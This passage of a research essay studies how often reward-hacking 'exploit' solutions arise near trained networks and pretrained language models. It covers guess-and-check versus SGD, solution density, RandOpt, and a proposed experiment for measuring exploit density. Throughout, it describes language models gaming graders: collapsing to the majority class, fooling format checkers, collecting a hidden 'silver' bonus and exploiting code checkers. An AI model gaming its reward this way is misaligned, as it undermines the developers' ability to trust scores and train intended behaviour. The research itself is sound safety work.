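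| Scaled to the size of each layer, the standard practice | About the same | 96.3% |

Large starting weights produce large outputs. Once such a network classifies all 16 images correctly, its training loss is close to zero, the gradients are tiny, and SGD practically stops while some images are still barely on the correct side of the decision boundary. With smaller starting weights, SGD keeps going and separates the two digits more clearly. The size of the starting weights doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change the answers of these ReLU networks.

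Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted the training images perfectly, yet further training improved nearly all of them on new images. Good solutions therefore took up only a small part of the space of perfect fits, and SGD moved into that part.

The two teams also disagreed about width. Chiang and colleagues reported that wider networks did better under guess and check when they compared networks with similar training loss. That comparison needs a correction for the size of the weights, because scaling up the weights lowers the loss without changing the answers. Peleg and Hein used a correction based on how steeply the output changes with the input, and got the opposite result. They preferred plain test accuracy, which needs no correction. Test accuracy hardly changed with width under guess and check, but rose with width under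 SGD. Extra layers reduced it under guess and check, and either reduced it or left it unchanged under SGD. They attributed this effect of depth to the architecture.

These results all come from very small two-class training sets, with at most 32 images of digits or 24 colour photographs. Beyond that, guess and check takes too much computation. Someone labelling 32 images by coin toss would get them all right about once in 4.3 billion tries. With ten classes and 30 images, random labels would all be right once in 10³⁰ tries.

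### Larger training sets

Other teams have estimated volumes instead of drawing random weights until some fit the training data. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) used the Wang-Landau algorithm on a small network that had to separate points on a spiral. Among the weight settings with no training errors, those that filled the most volume had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy rose with the number of layers.

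*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to four machine learning tasks. The researchers treated the weights as moving particles and used methods from molecular simulation to estimate how much volume lies at each combination of training loss and test performance. In the version published in 2026, they report that at low training loss, the states with the most volume generally performed better on the test than the states conventional training reached. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that in one of the examples it disappears when the network is wide enough.

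Peleg and Hein found that typical solutions were much worse than trained ones, while Yang and colleagues found them at least as good. Pakman and colleagues noticed that Yang's group had used far more training data, and looked at the sizes in between. They used Wang-Landau walks to find the most common test accuracy among binary-weight networks that made no mistakes on 30, 300 or 600 training images from the ten classes of MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They then trained the same architectures by full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the images at every step, and by SGD. Each cell gives test accuracy in per cent for random solutions / full-batch gradient descent / SGD.

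| Images and network | 30 training images | 300 training images | 600 training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
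| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

Gradient training's advantage shrinks in all twelve comparisons as the number of images rises from 30 to 300. From 300 to 600, it shrinks in eight and grows in four, three of them by about one percentage point or less. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture accounts for more of the result as data accumulate.

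Measuring the gap in percentage points makes this trend look stronger than I think it is. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so gaps tend to narrow as every method improves. On MNIST, random solutions of the base network made 1.7 times as many mistakes as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio also rose for the other two MNIST networks, but it fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. With 600 images, gradient training was still 5 to 14 points more accurate in every comparison, so the experiment doesn't reproduce Yang and colleagues' result that typical solutions do as well as trained ones.

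A difference of a few points in accuracy can mean an enormous difference in exploit share. For the base network with 600 MNIST images, the volume of perfect fits falls off rapidly on either side of 75.0% accuracy, while full-batch gradient descent averaged 88.5% with a spread of half a point. If the true threshold were 80%, almost every random solution would count as an exploit, but gradient descent would almost never produce one. If the threshold were 70%, hardly any solutions of either kind would be exploits.

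### Why more data helps guess and check

Pakman and colleagues also describe an argument by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and colleagues for why random solutions improve with data. Let p be the probability that random weights compute the intended function, and let the true threshold be an accuracy of 1 − ε on new examples.

1. An exploit is wrong on more than a share ε of possible examples, so it gets n randomly chosen training examples right with a probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ.
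2. The intended function always gets them right, provided the labels contain no errors. The networks that fit therefore have a total probability of at least p.
3. Averaged over training sets, the conditional exploit share is then at most

   (1 − ε)ⁿ / p.

If random weights compute the intended function once in a million draws and ε is 10%, 175 examples bring this limit below 1%. If they compute it once in 10²⁰ draws, 481 examples are enough. The number of examples grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, so guess and check can generalise well even when the intended function is so rare that finding it this way would take too much computation.

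Training can also miss good solutions that fill most of the volume. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only after much more training. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* found that generalising solutions had an especially large volume advantage in such networks, but that gradient-based training could still get stuck among solutions that generalise poorly. It explains this by comparing training to cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as a glass before it can crystallise.

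### What theory can prove about width and depth

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves results in both directions for a simplified model called matrix factorization. The task is to recover a table of numbers from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the table's entries. The network represents the table as a product of weight matrices, sometimes with a nonlinear function between them. The true table has low rank, meaning that a few patterns of rows and columns generate all of it. In the experiments, the table was 5 by 5 with rank one, so nine free numbers determined all 25 entries, and the network saw 15 measurements.

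The first theorem covers wide networks whose nonlinear function is antisymmetric, such as tanh. As the width grows, the entries of a randomly drawn table behave more and more like independent normal variables, so in the limit the training measurements give no information about the rest of the table. The chance that a network which fits the training data also does well elsewhere approaches the chance for a network drawn without regard to the data. Meeting the proxy threshold therefore becomes worthless as evidence about the true return, and the conditional exploit share approaches the share of all networks that miss the true threshold. In one such case, with two layers and no nonlinear function, an earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent recovers the table, so the share of networks by volume does not predict what training finds there.

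The second theorem covers deep networks with no nonlinear function. A product of many random matrices is almost always close to rank one. If the true table also has rank one, nearly every network that fits the measurements is close to the right answer, and the share that are not close falls at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the number of layers. Guess and check succeeds here because the architecture happens to favour the kind of table the designer wants.

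The experiments agreed with both theorems. Gradient descent did well at all widths and depths with linear and tanh networks, and somewhat less well with a variant of ReLU. Alexander and colleagues note that the theorems contain unspecified constants and assume different distributions of weights. They also note that the result on width holds for a fixed training threshold, which leaves open whether a much stricter threshold would make guess and check work at any given width.

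Depth had the opposite effect in Peleg and Hein's image classifiers, and width helped random solutions slightly in five of Pakman and colleagues' six comparisons. An experimenter can't assume that volume will predict what training finds in a new architecture just because it did in another.

### Exploits can outscore intended solutions

The volume hypothesis is about solutions with equal training accuracy. But an exploit may have a higher proxy return than any intended solution, in which case the gradient can favour it however little volume it occupies. The middle row of the corridor table resembles these studies. The studies have no counterpart to the first row, where looping beats reaching the goal.

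A simple formula shows how score and volume trade off. Suppose a search ends at each solution with a probability proportional to e^(βJ), where J is the proxy return and β sets how strongly the search prefers high returns. If exploits have volume Vₑ, intended solutions have volume Vᵢ, and exploits score higher by Δ, the odds of ending in an exploit are

(Vₑ / Vᵢ) × e^(βΔ) to 1.

When exploits and intended solutions score the same (Δ = 0), only volume matters. When exploits score higher, the search is more likely to find them even if they are 10²⁰ times rarer, provided βΔ is above about 46. Gradient descent isn't a search of this kind, and it may never find a high-scoring exploit if no path of small improvements leads there. But the formula shows why results from ties are weak evidence about exploits that score higher.

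Even in the image experiments, networks that classify every training image correctly are only partly tied, because their training loss can still differ and SGD keeps lowering it after the last mistake is fixed. Peleg and Hein's results fit this explanation. SGD matched guess and check when large weights left it almost no gradient to follow, and did better when the gradient lasted.

Each new labelled image can also rule out some networks that generalise badly, because the training and test images come from the same source. More experience doesn't do the same for an agent with a flawed reward. In the corridor, a looping agent collects 6 in every episode, so a thousand more episodes add nothing that would train it out of the loop. The shrinking gap that Pakman and colleagues found therefore offers no reassurance about flawed rewards.

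### The effective horizon

If volume predicts training poorly, measuring how well the rewards guide a learner might work better. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) developed such a measure with its 155 fully tabulated environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen, a set of generated games, and 33 gridworlds. All are deterministic, and episodes last between 10 and 200 steps.

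Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, trained for five million steps in each of the 155 environments. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of them and DQN in 117. In 104 environments, the action that works out best when all later actions are random is also optimal. PPO solved 80 of these (77%), but only 15 of the other 51 (29%).

The effective horizon turns this observation into a number. It is based on a simple planning algorithm with two settings, k and m.

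1. At the current time step, try every possible sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence, act at random until the episode ends. Do this m times and average the total rewards.
3. Fix the first action of the best sequence, move on to the next time step, and repeat.

With A actions and episodes of T steps, this takes T² × Aᵏ × m steps in total. The effective horizon H is the smallest value of k + log_A(m) that gives at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy, so the total can be written as

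T² × A^H.

For example, an environment with four actions that needs k = 1 and m = 16 has an effective horizon of 1 + 2 = 3.

Two of their examples show how this differs from counting. In both, there are four actions and 20 steps, and only one sequence of actions in about a trillion is optimal. In the first environment, only the complete sequence earns a reward, so the effective horizon is close to 20 and a learner has to try a large share of the trillion sequences. In the second, every correct action earns a reward of 1, so a few random trials at each step are enough to identify the right action, and the effective horizon stays small. It stays just as small if all these rewards come only at the end of the episode.

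Laidlaw and colleagues compared the effective horizon with four older ways of predicting how many steps an algorithm needs. The correlations in the table cover the environments the algorithm solved, and the accuracies show how often each measure correctly predicted whether the algorithm would succeed within five million steps.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Accuracy, PPO | Accuracy, DQN |
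|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of possible action sequences | 0.24 | 0.15 | 63% | 76% |
| Number of states and actions | 0.26 | 0.31 | 67% | 77% |
| Time for random behaviour to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 0.27 | 72% | 85% |
| Number of steps ahead whose rewards matter | 0.69 | 0.58 | 75% | 85% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 86% | 86% |

The effective horizon has the highest correlation for both algorithms, about as high as the correlation between PPO and DQN (0.77). Its accuracy for DQN is only one percentage point higher than that of two other predictors, and always predicting success would be right 61% of the time for PPO and 75% for DQN. The first three predictors ignore the rewards and do much worse at ranking environments by difficulty. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test the share of good policies, so the table does not directly show how well that share predicts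 training results.

They also made 77 versions of the gridworlds with extra rewards that guide the agent without changing which policies are optimal. These rewards leave the number of optimal policies the same but can change how fast an algorithm learns. The changes in learning speed predicted using the effective horizon correlated with the actual changes at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For DQN, the number of steps ahead whose rewards matter predicted the changes better, with a correlation of 0.70.

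To use the measure for exploits, one would compute it under the proxy reward and check whether the policy it makes easy to find is an exploit. The corridor gives a small example. Suppose an agent chooses its action in each cell on the first visit, by comparing the average proxy returns if it acts at random afterwards. It goes right in cells 1 and 2. In cell 3, with ten steps left, turning back is worth about 3.9, while the goal is worth 3, so it turns back and becomes an exploit. With the goal bonus at 6, turning back is worth about 5.5 and the agent takes the goal. The prediction changes in the same direction as the reach rate, while the exploit fraction stays at 6/16. (The planning algorithm itself can choose a different action at each time step. With the original bonus, it would turn back from cell 3 twice and then take the goal.)

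Calculating the effective horizon requires a full table of the environment, and Laidlaw and colleagues developed it only for deterministic environments with a fixed list of actions. It also doesn't account for generalisation, where an agent applies what it learned in one state to similar ones. But it can account for where training starts, because the random actions in the second step can be replaced with actions from any other policy, such as one trained on human play. Laidlaw and colleagues did this for 82 of the environments, starting PPO from pretrained policies, and report that the effective horizon accurately predicted how much pretraining changed the amount of training PPO needed.

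## Dense sampling around a pretrained language model

Drawing random weights until a language model works is almost certainly hopeless, as Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for Pythia 31M suggests. An experimenter can instead start from pretrained weights, which already work, and count the exploit solutions among nearby models. Each nearby model gets a proxy score and a true score, as before.

The result covers only the neighbourhood of one pretrained model's weights, and it depends on how far from those weights the experimenter samples. But fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained model to a task, starts from the same weights, so counting solutions in this neighbourhood is more relevant than counting them across all of weight space.

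### Grids over a few directions

The simplest approach is to pick a few directions in weight space and move the model along them in even steps. A direction is a list with one number per weight. With two directions u and v, the models to test are θ + au + bv, where θ is the pretrained weights and a and b each take a fixed set of values.

The number of models is the number of values raised to the power of the number of directions. The last column assumes the speed reported in *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026), where testing 2,000 variants of a model with 7 billion weights on 200 problems each took 3.2 minutes on 200 graphics processors.

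| Directions | Values per direction | Models | Answers to grade | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 | 2,601 | 520,200 | 4 minutes |
| 3 | 21 | 9,261 | 1.9 million | 15 minutes |
| 13 | 3 | 1,594,323 | 319 million | 43 hours |

The third grid is small enough to enumerate only because it is so coarse. With 51 values in each of 13 directions, it would contain about 10²² models. Using three values per direction (one step back, no change, one step forward) also leaves the area near the pretrained model almost empty. Only 26 of the 1.6 million models are a single step away, and the typical one is nearly three steps away. A random sample avoids this problem because its precision depends on the number of draws, not the number of directions.

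The advantage of a grid is that it can show whether the exploits form one region or many, and whether the proxy score rises steadily toward them. One natural choice is the plane through three models: the pretrained one, a copy fine-tuned to use a loophole, and a copy fine-tuned to do the task properly. However, the share of exploits in that plane would be weak evidence of how common exploits are, since one of the plane's two directions was chosen because it leads to an exploit.

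### How few directions does fine-tuning need?

A grid over a handful of directions is useful only if moving along those directions can change what the model does. In 2020, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta found that fine-tuning often works inside a surprisingly small random subspace. In such experiments, the weights are θ + Pz, where P is a fixed random matrix and z is a short list of numbers, and only z is trained. The task's intrinsic dimension is the length of the shortest z that achieves most of the benefit of full fine-tuning.

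Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took this much further. They started from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard method that leaves each weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. Even at its smallest setting, LoRA trains about 3 million numbers in a model with 8 billion weights. Their version, TinyLoRA, replaces W with

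W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vₖPₖ)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W that picks out its strongest directions, and the small matrices P₁ to Pₖ are random and fixed. Only the numbers v₁ to vₖ change in training, and many weight matrices can share them.

Reinforcement learning with 13 such numbers (26 bytes) raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy worked solutions, reached only 83% with the same 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked solution contains a lot of detail irrelevant to getting the answer right, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, all of it relevant.

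The 15-point gain may overstate how much the model's reasoning improved. In a second set of experiments, which used harder training problems, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before any training and 91.8% with 13 trained numbers. The untrained model therefore scored 12 points higher than in the first set-up, which differences in the prompt or in how the checker reads answers could explain. The gains were larger on harder tests. The average score over six maths tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion weights.

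Smaller models needed more trainable parameters, and Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models for the same performance. Morris and colleagues tested the models only on mathematics. They suggest that the models already had the knowledge they needed and that training mainly changed their style, for example by making their answers longer.

The same reasoning applies to a flawed reward. If using a loophole takes only a change of habit, 13 numbers might be enough to encode that change, although nobody seems to have tested this. Even 13 numbers have too many possible settings to list. They take up 26 bytes, which have 2²⁰⁸ possible values (about 4 × 10⁶²), so a grid with three values per direction covers a tiny part of the settings training can reach.

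### Solution density

Gan and Isola measured how many neighbours of a pretrained model beat it, without choosing any directions. They add an independent random number to every weight and define the solution density as

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

where s is the score on a task, m is a margin, and each entry of ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. In words, δ(m) is the chance that a random neighbour beats the original by at least m. They set σ to 0.005.

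Gan and Isola tested instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights, and the density rose with model size at every margin. With 500 neighbours per model, the share that at least matched the original on GSM8K rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. In Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%. They say small models are in a "needle in a haystack" regime, while large ones sit in a thicket of good solutions.

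Some of that rise may occur because larger models tolerate noise better. At a margin of zero, a neighbour that behaves exactly like the original counts as a solution. If the same σ damages a small model and barely affects a large one, the density will rise with size even if neither has any better neighbours. Densities at larger margins, such as five percentage points, don't have this problem, and they also rose. Still, measurements at a single noise scale can't show whether a low density comes from a shortage of good neighbours or a low tolerance for noise.

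Gan and Isola built a toy version to find out where thickets come from. They used a small network that predicts the next value of a curve, and tested 1,000 random neighbours on a straight line. Without pretraining, the neighbours hardly differed from one another and none fitted the line. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, they continued the line in many different ways, and some fitted it well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the original network already fitted the line almost perfectly, so its neighbours could hardly improve on it. Variety in the pretraining data seems to have produced the useful neighbours in this network, but Gan and Isola don't claim to know whether the same is true of language models.

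The neighbours were also specialists. Gan and Isola ranked 500 of them on seven tasks, including maths, programming, story writing and chemistry, and found that those that improved most on one task often got worse at others. They measure this specialisation as one minus the average correlation between the rankings for each pair of tasks, and it also rose with model size.

RandOpt turns guess and check into a training method. It draws up to 5,000 neighbours of the pretrained model, scores each on 200 problems, keeps the best 50, and has them vote on the answers to new problems. On most tasks, the vote matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods that used the same amount of training computation, though it requires running 50 models for each answer. The largest gain was on Countdown, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 10.8% to 63.6%.

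A high density also makes training results harder to interpret. Other researchers have found that training on random or wrong rewards sometimes improves a model. Gan and Isola suggest this is partly because, if most directions lead to a higher score, a direction set by a wrong reward often will too. An experimenter who trains on a flawed reward and sees the true score rise should therefore check how much it rises under random noise alone.

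### Better reasoning or better formatting

A neighbour can score higher without being better at the task. GSM8K's strict checker rejects a correct final answer unless it follows a required marker. Gan and Isola broke down the gain of one RandOpt ensemble built from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The ensemble scored 86.7% on 1,319 test problems.

- 19.0 points came from problems that the original model had solved but had answered in the wrong format.
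- 12.3 points came from problems that the original model had got wrong.
- The ensemble lost 0.7 points on problems that the original model had answered correctly.

These figures imply that the original model scored about 56% under the strict checker, and that around 60% of the gross gain came from formatting. They come from a vote among 50 selected neighbours, so they don't measure the share of single neighbours that improve only the format. A good part of the gain from GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, also came from formatting.

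Solution density uses one score, so it counts both kinds of improvement equally. Suppose the original model solves 750 of 1,000 problems but puts only 560 of those answers in the right place. Neighbour A also solves 750 and puts 740 in the right place, while neighbour B solves 800 and puts 600 in the right place. The checker's score rises by 18 percentage points for A and 4 for B, so a search that keeps the highest scorers would choose A, even though only B is better at maths.

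Whether A is an exploit depends on the true threshold. If the true objective is a correct answer in any format, A has the same true score as the original. A is then an exploit if the threshold is above that score, and an intended solution if the threshold equals it. Neither label fits very well, since a correct answer in the requested place is harmless and probably what the designer wanted. But the same search would also pick a neighbour that fools the checker, and the density would include that neighbour as a solution.

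Gan and Isola count any neighbour that does well on the benchmark as an expert, and they expect thickets of formats and personalities as well as of skills. In an example from image generation, they scored variants of a model on how well their pictures matched the word "blue", regardless of the prompt, and the search found variants that made bluish pictures.

### Random biases on a frozen model

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced RandOpt's gains and then obtained most of them without touching the weights. A language model writes by giving every word or word fragment in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and choosing the next one on that basis. Dufour and colleagues replaced each weight perturbation with an output bias:

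1. Draw one random number for every item in the vocabulary.
2. Add these numbers to the logits at every step and for every problem, and always choose the item with the highest total.
3. Repeat with new random numbers, score each set of biases on 200 problems, keep the best 50, and let them vote.

Each set of biases slightly changes how likely the model is to produce particular words. Using these biases raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 63.3% to 81.3%. Weight perturbation reached 74.7% with the same number of draws.

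That comparison makes the output biases look better than they are. Both methods had 1,000 draws, and weight perturbation reached 80.7% with 5,000. Dufour and colleagues also reran the comparison with Gan and Isola's code and 5,000 draws per method, on four models and seven tasks. The methods did not differ significantly in 22 of the 28 cases. Output biases were better in three of the others and worse in three.

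Much of the gain comes from voting. Dufour and colleagues scored 77.7% on MATH-500 without selection by sampling 50 ordinary answers per problem from the unmodified OLMo model and taking the most common one. Selection mattered more for weaker models, whose ordinary answers were often too unreliable for a vote to help.

The selected neighbours did not look much like experts either. OLMo's best neighbour on Countdown gained 11 points on the 200 problems used to select it but only 2.4 on new ones. On new problems, a sample of top-ranked neighbours averaged 69.7%, random neighbours 69.4% and the original model 67.7%. Random neighbours therefore beat the original slightly, which fits Gan and Isola's density result, but selecting the top-ranked ones added only another 0.3 points.

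Dufour and colleagues explain the match between the two methods with a first-order approximation, in which a small change to weights anywhere in the network shifts the output logits by an amount roughly proportional to the change. The approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the word choices that the noise changed at a noise scale of 0.001, but only 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured density at 0.005, where the explanation is much weaker, at least for OLMo, the only model in this test.

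Their results therefore undermine one interpretation of the RandOpt gains, but not the density measurements. The researchers say useful structure may still exist around pretrained weights, and that models with more than 7 billion weights, which they did not test, might behave differently.

One of their results comes very close to a measured exploit. In a chemistry task, the model has to sort reactions into ten classes, and a program that always names the most common class would score 31.9%. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 6.3%. After selection and voting, weight noise and output biases each raised its score to exactly 31.9%, the same as that program's. In an earlier run with weight noise, the ensemble named the most common class for 76% of the test reactions.

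The OLMo results show why a second score is needed. In one comparison on this task, output biases reached 42.7% accuracy, against 39.4% for weight noise. They scored higher because they made the model predict the most common class more often, and their balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, was lower (26.7% against 29.7%). If plain accuracy is the proxy and balanced accuracy is the true objective, the method that scores higher on the proxy does worse on the true objective.

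### Behaviours with wide and narrow regions

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer another explanation for thickets. They studied what LoRA adds to a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer, and found that most of it was the same for every input. They then trained only that constant part, as one vector per layer. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, accuracy averaged 74.6% with the constant vectors, 74.5% with LoRA and 62.0% with no adaptation. On this view, the model can already do the task, and adding the same vectors for every input is enough to make it do so.

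Each behaviour has a region of pushes that produce it. Gröger and colleagues measured the size of this region for nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language or returning the last word of the input. They varied the strength and direction of each trained push and recorded how often it kept at least half its effect. In the median case, it did so at 0.61 to 1.86 times its trained strength, and after a rotation of up to 50 degrees.

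They compared these regions with a random search like Gan and Isola's. For each behaviour, they drew 300 weight perturbations, kept the 20 best, and counted as experts those that still improved the behaviour on new inputs. Behaviours with wider regions tended to have more experts, with a rank correlation of 0.43 across 72 model-behaviour pairs. The search found at least one expert for 17% of the pairs in the widest quarter and for none in the narrowest.

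This modestly supports the explanation. The 72 pairs aren't independent, because they come from the same nine behaviours in each of the eight models where the search found any expert. The measure also gives the share of experts among 20 preselected neighbours, not among all neighbours. Behaviours that the trained push produced strongly tended to have wide regions, so width may partly reflect how well the model can do the behaviour at all.

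If the pattern holds for exploits, adding random noise to the weights should often produce exploits that need only a general habit, such as always naming the most common class or keeping answers short. Exploits that need new information should be much rarer near the pretrained weights. Gröger and colleagues found a similar difference in LoRA, whose constant part kept 92% of the gain on simple rules that the models could already follow, but 74% on arbitrary codes and look-up tables. The boat race had the same bias towards exploits that need little specification.

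### How to measure exploit density

No published study seems to have measured the density of exploits around a pretrained model, although a brief search could have missed one. Some recent work comes close. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) records how often models exploit the evaluation while working through tasks with software tools, but it measures trained agents, not the models near them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares reward hacking through weight updates, prompt changes and selection among outputs. It argues that distance from the starting model is informative about exploits only if it is informative about the grader's errors.

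The definition needs only a small change to Gan and Isola's. Let s be the proxy score and t the true score. The exploit density is

η(m, k) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m and t(θ + ε) < t(θ) + k]

where m is the required gain on the proxy and k the required gain on the true objective. Dividing η(m, k) by δ(m) gives the conditional exploit share. With k = 0, only neighbours that do worse than the original on the true objective count as exploits. With k = m, a neighbour is also an exploit if its true gain is smaller than m, and this includes those that only fix the format. Reporting both values shows how much of the density is harmless.

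An experiment could go as follows.

1. Choose a task with a known loophole. The chemistry task is a cheap one to begin with, because naming the most common class raises accuracy and both scores come from the same answers. Another option is a set of programming problems where the model can see the tests and write code that passes only those. The original model should use the loophole sometimes but not always, so that its use can go up or down.
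2. Write a separate check of true success, such as hidden tests or balanced accuracy, and record format errors as a third score. The search must never use the true score to select neighbours.
3. Fix the prompt, the length limit and the way the model chooses words. The unmodified OLMo model scored 51.0% on MATH-500 when Dufour and colleagues cut answers off at 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments), and 63.3% when they allowed 2,048. With a tight limit, a neighbour can gain points just by being brief.
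4. Test the classifier on a model fine-tuned to use the loophole and another fine-tuned to do the task properly. If the first doesn't come out as an exploit, the thresholds or the true check are wrong.
5. Draw 1,000 neighbours at each of several noise scales, for example 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005. Do this for noise in all the weights, in a single layer and in a TinyLoRA subspace. The subspace needs its own scales, because the same σ applied to 13 numbers is a very different change to the model.
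6. Draw the same number of output biases as a control. Set their size so that they change about as many word choices on a fixed set of texts as the weight noise does.
7. Score every neighbour on 200 problems, then retest those near or above the proxy threshold on new ones. The 11-point gain that shrank to 2.4 shows why the first scores aren't enough.

Testing three kinds of weight noise and one kind of output bias at four scales each requires 16,000 models and 3.2 million answers before the retests. At the speed of Gan and Isola's cluster, this would take about 26 minutes on 200 processors, or 85 hours on one. Tasks with longer answers would take longer.

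The output-bias control tests whether an exploit needs a change inside the network. If random biases produce as many exploits as weight noise, favoring certain words is probably enough to exploit the loophole, and a high density of exploits is little evidence about the weights. If weight noise produces many more, the exploit probably depends on the network processing the input differently. Comparing the single layer with the whole network is a weaker test, since noise in one layer recovered most of the RandOpt gain in Dufour and colleagues' experiments.

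The noise scale matters because exploits can make up a larger share of proxy gains even as they become rarer. The invented results below are for 1,000 neighbours at each scale, counting only gains of five points or more as proxy gains.

| | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.002 | σ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours with a proxy gain | 120 | 260 | 90 |
| True score up by five points or more | 30 | 50 | 5 |
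| True score unchanged or up by less than five | 80 | 150 | 15 |
| True score down | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Exploit density, k = 0 | 1% | 6% | 7% |
| Exploit density, k = 5 points | 9% | 21% | 8.5% |
| Conditional exploit share, k = 0 | 8% | 23% | 78% |
| Conditional exploit share, k = 5 points | 75% | 81% | 94% |

With k at five points, exploit density falls from 21% to 8.5% between the last two scales, while the conditional share rises from 81% to 94%. Heavy noise has damaged most of the models, and those that still gain on the proxy are mainly exploits. Some may be accidental exploits, because if the grader is a language model that accepts blank or formulaic answers, as some judges in Lyu and colleagues' study did, a neighbour too damaged to solve anything could score well by giving such an answer. The experimenter should read a sample of the answers before concluding that noise uncovers hidden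 strategies.

Gan and Isola's measure of specialisation also works with the proxy and true scores, where it is one minus the correlation between the neighbours' rankings on the two. It is near 0 if the scores rise and fall together, near 1 if they are unrelated, and above 1 if neighbours that gain on one tend to lose on the other. The measure needs no thresholds, so it complements the densities well. Repeating it across model sizes would show whether the proxy and true rankings become less correlated in larger models, as the rankings for different tasks did in Gan and Isola's experiments.

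The last step is to compare the conditional exploit share with the results of many training runs on the proxy, all starting from the same pretrained weights and staying inside the same TinyLoRA subspace. A second comparison can be made without training, by splitting the neighbours into batches and counting how often the highest scorer in a batch is an exploit. That frequency can differ from the conditional share because the highest scorer is usually well above the threshold, where exploits may be more or less common.

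## What a toy exploit fraction can and cannot say about training language models

Without a measured density of exploits around a pretrained model, people who want a number have to take one from a toy environment. They can use a toy exploit fraction to refute a general claim, rank two graders, show which measure an argument relies on, and test an estimator. They can't use it to predict how often a language model will exploit its reward.

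### What a toy count can settle

A toy environment can refute a claim about all systems, because one counterexample is enough. In the corridor, the conditional exploit share was 75% when every policy had equal weight but 15% when policies came from random network weights, so it is false that most high-scoring solutions are exploits however one counts them. A toy can't refute the weaker claim that most high-scoring solutions are exploits in most environments, because nobody has a representative sample of environments. Most claims about language models are of this weaker kind.

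Anyone who cites the 75% as a reason to expect an exploit is assuming that training is equally likely to produce each policy, and needs a separate argument for that.

To rank two graders, the experimenter changes only the proxy reward and keeps the solutions, the measure and the thresholds fixed. If the corridor's proxy paid only for the first entry into cell 2, looping would earn 1 and reaching the goal would still earn 4, so the number of exploits would fall from six to none. This ranking holds under every measure, because the new grader has no exploit that the old one lacked. Similarly, adding tests to a suite cannot add exploits, because any program that passes the longer suite also passes the shorter one. When each grader has exploits that the other lacks, the ranking can depend on the measure.

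A grader with fewer exploits can still produce more hacking. For *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect trained a language model with 1 billion weights to write short texts under rules such as "do not use any commas", and secretly added a bonus for the word "silver". Adding a rule against the letter v meant that no text could satisfy every rule and also collect the bonus, but it encouraged the hack. Prime Intellect's explanation is that the extra rule made the score for following the rules hard to improve, which left the bonus as the main way to raise the reward.

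Toy environments also let an experimenter check an estimator against an exact count, although passing that check doesn't guarantee that the estimator will work on a language model. EleutherAI needed such a check when it used importance sampling to try to estimate how often GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, exploited flawed code checkers.

1. Start the model's reasoning with words that make an exploit likely.
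2. Let the model continue, and record how often it produces an exploit.
3. Scale each success down according to how unlikely the model was to write those opening words by itself.

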